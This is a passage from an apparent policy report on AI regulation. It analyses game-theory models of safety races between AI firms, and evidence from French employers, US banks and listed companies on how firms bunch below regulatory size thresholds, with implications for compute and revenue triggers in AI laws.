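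In their basic model, the effect of a dollar depends on influence divided by benefit. Let the joint project be public trust in AI, which one serious accident could destroy. Suppose the large laboratory has an influence of 60 on that trust and gains 30 from it, while the biology company has an influence of 20 and gains 2:

| Firm | Influence | Benefit | Effect of a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | 60 | 30 | 2 |
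| Biology company | 20 | 2 | 10 |

With these invented numbers, a dollar does five times as much at the biology company, even though the large laboratory has three times the influence. Binding only the leaders would be a mistake here, because they already have strong reasons to be careful. If the biology company's influence were 2 instead of 20, its figure would fall to 1 and the large laboratory would be the better target.

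A penalty for skipping safety can change a firm's incentives much as a subsidy does, but it costs the government a different amount. Checking on many 30-person companies might cost more than checking on a few laboratories. Nobody has measured firms' influence or benefits in this sense, so the result is more useful for identifying a weak argument for targeting size than for choosing a threshold.

### Races between unequal firms

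Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022) give a more encouraging account of regulating a minority of firms in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*. They take Han and colleagues' race, in which firms copy whatever earns their competitors the most, and place the firms in networks. In some networks every firm has a similar number of connections, while in others a few firms have very many.

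They find that when firms differ widely in how connected they are, there is less conflict between what firms do and what would be best for them all, so regulators have less need to intervene. When a regulator does intervene, targeting a few participants can influence the whole population. This implies that if a law binds only the leading firms and they act carefully, the others may do the same.

But a leader in this model is a firm that many others compete with and copy, which need not be the one with the most revenue or compute. The large laboratory probably fits. The biology company sells different products to different customers, so it may not be watching the laboratory. If it isn't, regulating the laboratory would do little to change the biology company's behaviour.

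Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are less optimistic about leaving followers alone. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to advance their AI's capability, from pausing to racing. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a racing firm. Once either firm's capability passes the level that safety research has reached, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

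In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the leading firm's capability. In the equilibrium where firms cooperate, the firm behind always races to catch up. The leader may wait for it, but races on if safety is too far behind. Firms that are level with each other at the safety line advance together at the pace of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

Suppose safety research moves at half of racing speed, and the risk of disaster is constant once a firm is past the line. Let a firm's own progress raise its profits at a rate of 2 per period, its rival's progress lower them at a rate of 1, and the firm discount future profits at a rate of 3. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions then give three cases:

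- **Disaster rate below 0.5:** both firms race, and lasting cooperation from a tie at the safety line is not an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state.
- **Between 0.5 and 1:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above 1:** pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of circumstances is not.

Fudenberg and Koh don't model a law that binds only one firm, but their formulas can show its effect. Take a disaster rate of 0.7 and two firms level at the safety line:

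| What the firm does | What its rival does | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.40 |
| Races | Races in response | 1 ÷ (3 − 2 + 1 + 0.7) = 0.37 |
| Races | Must keep pacing by law | 1 ÷ (3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.45 |

Without a law, the firms can both keep pacing because each knows that the other would respond to a race by racing. If a law required only one of them to pace, that firm could no longer respond this way, and the exempt firm would gain by racing ahead. A rule for one firm could therefore break cooperation that both would have kept up voluntarily. Above a rate of 1, the exempt firm would rather pace anyway, and below 0.5, only a rule covering both firms could make them pace. This result is worse than in the earlier two-firm game, where a strict rule for one firm could lead its exempt rival to choose safety.

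If the regulated firm starts ahead, the law at least delays the point at which either firm passes the safety line. Suppose the regulated firm must stay at the line, and its exempt rival starts half a unit of capability behind and gains half a unit per period. The rival reaches the line after one period, and neither firm is past it before then. A capability trigger would cover the rival at that point, but a revenue trigger might not if the rival were a firm like the new laboratory.

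None of the laws in the six-firm table requires a firm to slow down, so the calculation applies to a stricter law than any of them. The model, like Han and colleagues', leaves out harm to people outside the race, so firms may choose pacing less often than society would want.

Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the numbers above, voluntary pacing lasts only if the delay is no longer than about a fifth of a period. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. SB 53 already requires large developers to summarize risks from internal use, but these summaries would do less to shorten it, because they go to the state confidentially and the new laboratory doesn't have to send them at all.

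## How firms behave near a regulatory line

A firm may change its size or the uses of its products to avoid a duty. It has the most reason to do so when crossing a threshold brings many duties at once.

Suppose a law's heavier duties cost a company $10 million a year and start once its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, so at exactly $500 million it earns $100 million. One more sale triggers the duties, and its profit drops to about $90 million. To get back to $100 million, it needs this much extra revenue:

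Compliance cost ÷ profit margin = $10 million ÷ 0.20 = $50 million

The company must therefore reach $550 million to earn as much as it did at the threshold. If it could reach only $530 million, it would make $96 million after compliance costs and would do better to stop at $500 million. If it could reach $800 million, it would make $150 million and have no reason to stop.

The same jump matters more at a lower threshold. SB 53 once had a revenue threshold of $100 million, at which a company with these costs would have had to grow by 50% to recover its profit. At the current threshold of $500 million, it has to grow by 10%.

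Legislators can also shrink the gap by introducing the duties gradually:

| How the $10 million in duties starts | Largest jump in cost | Revenue at which profit recovers |
|---|---|---|
| All at $500 million | $10 million | $550 million |
| Half at $500 million, half at $600 million | $5 million | $525 million, then $625 million |
| Five equal steps, $50 million apart | $2 million | $10 million past each step |
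| 5 cents per dollar of revenue between $500 million and $700 million | None | No gap |

In the last row, each extra dollar of revenue adds 15 cents to profit, so the company always gains by growing. A fee is easy to scale this way, but a duty such as publishing a safety framework can't be scaled, so legislators have to impose it in steps. The three state laws start all their heavier duties at $500 million, while the FRONTIER Act would reserve outside assessments for a higher tier.

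### French employers at 50 workers

If a jump in duties at a threshold changes firms' behaviour, unusually many firms should be just below it, a pattern economists call bunching. The best-known example is in France, where employers take on many new duties at 50 employees, including setting up a works council to represent staff, creating a health and safety committee and sending the Labour Ministry detailed information on their employees.

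Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. The number of firms normally falls with size according to a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The French data had a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above it. Beyond the dip, the line resumed at a lower level, which suggested that the duties made each worker more expensive and kept larger firms smaller too.

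Garicano and colleagues calculated from these departures that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The larger figure comes mainly from unemployment, so it is of little use for estimating what a threshold would cost in an industry with a few well-paid engineers.

The bulge may also have come mostly from under-reporting. Employers had reported the headcounts themselves, in their tax returns. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated each firm's size from payroll records, which are harder to manipulate, and the bulge at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their payroll headcount rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms became more likely to leave out one employee at exactly 50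 employees, and two at exactly 51.

Under-reporting carried little risk, because the headcount in a tax return didn't affect the firm's tax and an error brought no tax penalty. It could also help a firm avoid a works council. The legal test was hard to apply because it required more than 50 full-time equivalents for at least 12 months in the previous three years, and a union looking for firms without a works council usually had only the reported headcount. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from around 25% to 60% once the reported headcount passed 49.

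Askenazy and colleagues therefore distrust cost estimates that assume firms above the threshold comply. Garicano and colleagues say their results hold when they allow for evasion, so the cost is still in dispute. According to ITIF (2021), a related study by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the rules held back innovation among firms just below 50 employees. Askenazy and colleagues include it among the studies that generally rely on reported headcounts.

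### American banks and listed companies

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, gave banks new duties at $10 billion in assets and more at $50 billion. At the lower threshold, a bank had to run yearly stress tests, accept a cap on debit-card fees and report to a new consumer protection agency.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, compared the number of banks on each side of the Dodd-Frank Act's asset thresholds before and after the act. For every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion before the act and 0.42 afterwards. They found no similar bunching just below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties started, so banks were not simply choosing round numbers.

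To turn this pattern into a cost, Alvero and colleagues estimated the size of the largest bank that would rather shrink than comply. Without the rules, it would have had about $11 billion in assets. By shrinking to $10 billion it gives up 9% of its size but far less of its profit, because banks pay more for each extra dollar of funding and so earn little on the last dollars they lend. In the model, the lost share of profit is roughly half the square of the cut:

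½ × 0.09² ≈ 0.4%

This bank is indifferent between shrinking and complying, so compliance must also cost it about 0.4% of its profits. The duties at $50 billion add another 0.11%, bringing the total to $4.16 million a year for a bank of that size. Industry surveys had estimated the act's cost at 1.8% to 9.9% of profits. Much of the bunching disappeared after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, which suggests that the rules had caused it.

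By the same calculation, even a cheap rule can cause a lot of bunching. In the example of the $500 million threshold, every dollar of revenue was equally profitable, so a firm that stayed small gave up substantial profit. If a firm's last dollars of growth earn almost nothing, a modest compliance cost is enough reason to stay below the threshold.

Listed companies stayed below regulatory thresholds without shrinking their business. Several American disclosure rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Companies with a float above $75 million, for example, had to hire an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) studied thresholds at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They compared years when each rule applied with years when it did not, and found companies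 bunching just below the threshold only when the rule applied.

Companies just below the thresholds had replaced equity with debt and paid out more to shareholders, but they invested as much as before. They were also more likely to release bad news, which can depress the share price, in the quarter when regulators measure the float.

Ewens and colleagues inferred the cost of the rules from how much a company loses by carrying too much debt. In the version published in 2024, they estimate that each rule costs companies near its threshold 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value, and that the rules together cost the median listed company 4.3%.

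These estimates depend on earlier research into the cost of excess debt. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* warns that bunching alone does not reveal compliance costs, because nobody can observe what it costs a company to manage its float. The paper finds only modest bunching at $75 million, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The 2022 version by Ewens and colleagues used data from 2003 to 2007 for that threshold, so the two results are compatible. However, a cost inferred from those years may not apply later.

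### Whether AI developers would do the same

The studies cover employers, banks and listed companies. They contain no evidence on whether any AI developer has kept a training run below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid a law.

Bunching among AI models would also be hard to detect. Alvero and colleagues had about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks, while Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 24 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. Suppose ten models fall close to that threshold, and each is equally likely to be just above or just below it. Seven or more would be below it about one time in six, even if no developer cared about the law. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are also usually too rough to show which side a model is on.

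A single model below a threshold is even weaker evidence of how firms respond to thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was below the American threshold, but OpenAI released the model months before SB 53 became law.

Fast growth makes bunching less likely. A company whose revenue grows from $300 million to $900 million in a year never has to decide whether to stop at $500 million. Likewise, a developer might go from 5 × 10^25 training operations to 2 × 10^26 in one step. A developer that is growing slowly and would end up only slightly above the threshold has a stronger incentive to stop below it.

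Such a developer would usually have to accept a weaker model. Suppose it planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cut it to 10^26. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, better methods would make up for the cut in about two months. A cut from 4 × 10^26 to 10^26 would set the developer back by about 15 months. Few leading developers would accept a 15-month delay to avoid publishing a transparency report, but some might give up two months to avoid a law as demanding as SB 1047.

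Developers could also dispute what counts as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this ambiguity may give companies an incentive to keep their models just below a threshold. Regulators who suspected this might investigate how laboratories train their models, at considerable expense to both sides and without a matching gain in safety. French employers had a similar opportunity, because they could change the number they reported more easily than they could change their workforce. Precise counting rules would help, as would third-party records such as a cloud company's bills.

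### Splitting a company

A company can also try to stay below a revenue or spending threshold by splitting into smaller companies. If a law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, one owner could spend $1.2 billion through three companies that spend $400 million each, and none of them would exceed the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this risk and point to several existing legal remedies. Courts can "pierce the veil", disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners. Bankruptcy courts can combine the assets and debts of related companies, and labour law sometimes treats closely connected companies as one employer. Banking regulators apply common-control tests, which depend on whether the same people control several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these methods to work especially well for frontier AI, because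 so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split one would be obvious.

However, their sample wording covers "an individual or entity" and does not add affiliates' spending together. A regulator using it would have to persuade a court to treat the three companies as one. The state laws avoid that step for revenue because their definition of a large frontier developer includes affiliates' revenue. American securities rules have long defined an affiliate similarly, as anyone who "controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with" the company.

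Whether an investor controls a developer can still be disputed. Suppose a frontier developer has $300 million in revenue, and an investor with $50 billion in revenue owns 30% of its shares. The developer has the heavier duties only if the investor controls it. That may depend on voting rights and contracts that outsiders can't see, so regulators would need the power to demand this information.

Counting affiliates together prevents a firm from splitting itself up to stay below a threshold, but it doesn't prevent the firm from actually shrinking. The Dodd-Frank Act applies to the company at the top of each banking group, yet banks still bunched below its thresholds.

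Legislators can make brief reductions less useful by measuring size over a longer period. The stress-test rule uses a bank's average assets over four quarters. Under the state laws, a developer with revenue of $520 million, $490 million and $530 million in successive years would leave the heavier tier for one year. A test based on its three-year average, about $513 million, would keep it covered.

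### Restating a product's purpose

Under a context trigger, a firm can avoid duties by changing what its product is for, or what it says the product is for. The financial incentive resembles the one at a revenue threshold. Suppose the duties for high-risk systems cost a software firm $1 million a year, and it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before that cost. If selling to recruiters triggers the duties, the firm needs at least $5 million a year in revenue from them to break even. If they bring in only $2 million, it would do better to stop selling to them.

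If a firm that sells hiring software removes the function that ranks applicants and keeps only the one that puts CVs into a standard layout, the product no longer poses the risk the law addresses. Employers may lose a useful tool, but the firm has not evaded the law. The case is harder when a firm leaves the software unchanged and describes it as a general document organiser.

Relabelling a system has limited effect under the AI Act, because the system's intended purpose also depends on how the provider advertises it. If a firm calls its product a document organiser but advertises it to recruiters as a way to find the best candidates, a regulator can use those advertisements as evidence against the firm.

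A provider can also forbid regulated uses in its terms. Suppose the maker of a general-purpose chatbot bans its use in recruitment, and an employer uses it to rank applicants anyway. The employer may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The ban may protect the chatbot's maker, but it doesn't help the applicants unless someone enforces it. A legislature could require a provider that relies on such a ban to act when it learns that customers are breaking it. Complying would be easier for a company that hosts its model than for one that has released it for download.

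In Colorado, an employer's duties depend on how it uses a tool, so the seller's description matters less. But an employer can still try to avoid those duties by saying that its recruiter gave the scores almost no weight. Employers in New York City similarly decide for themselves whether a tool counts under Local Law 144. A regulator could test a Colorado employer's claim by comparing the scores with the recruiter's decisions. If the recruiter interviewed the 20 highest-scoring applicants out of 400 in one hiring round after another, the claim would be hard to believe.
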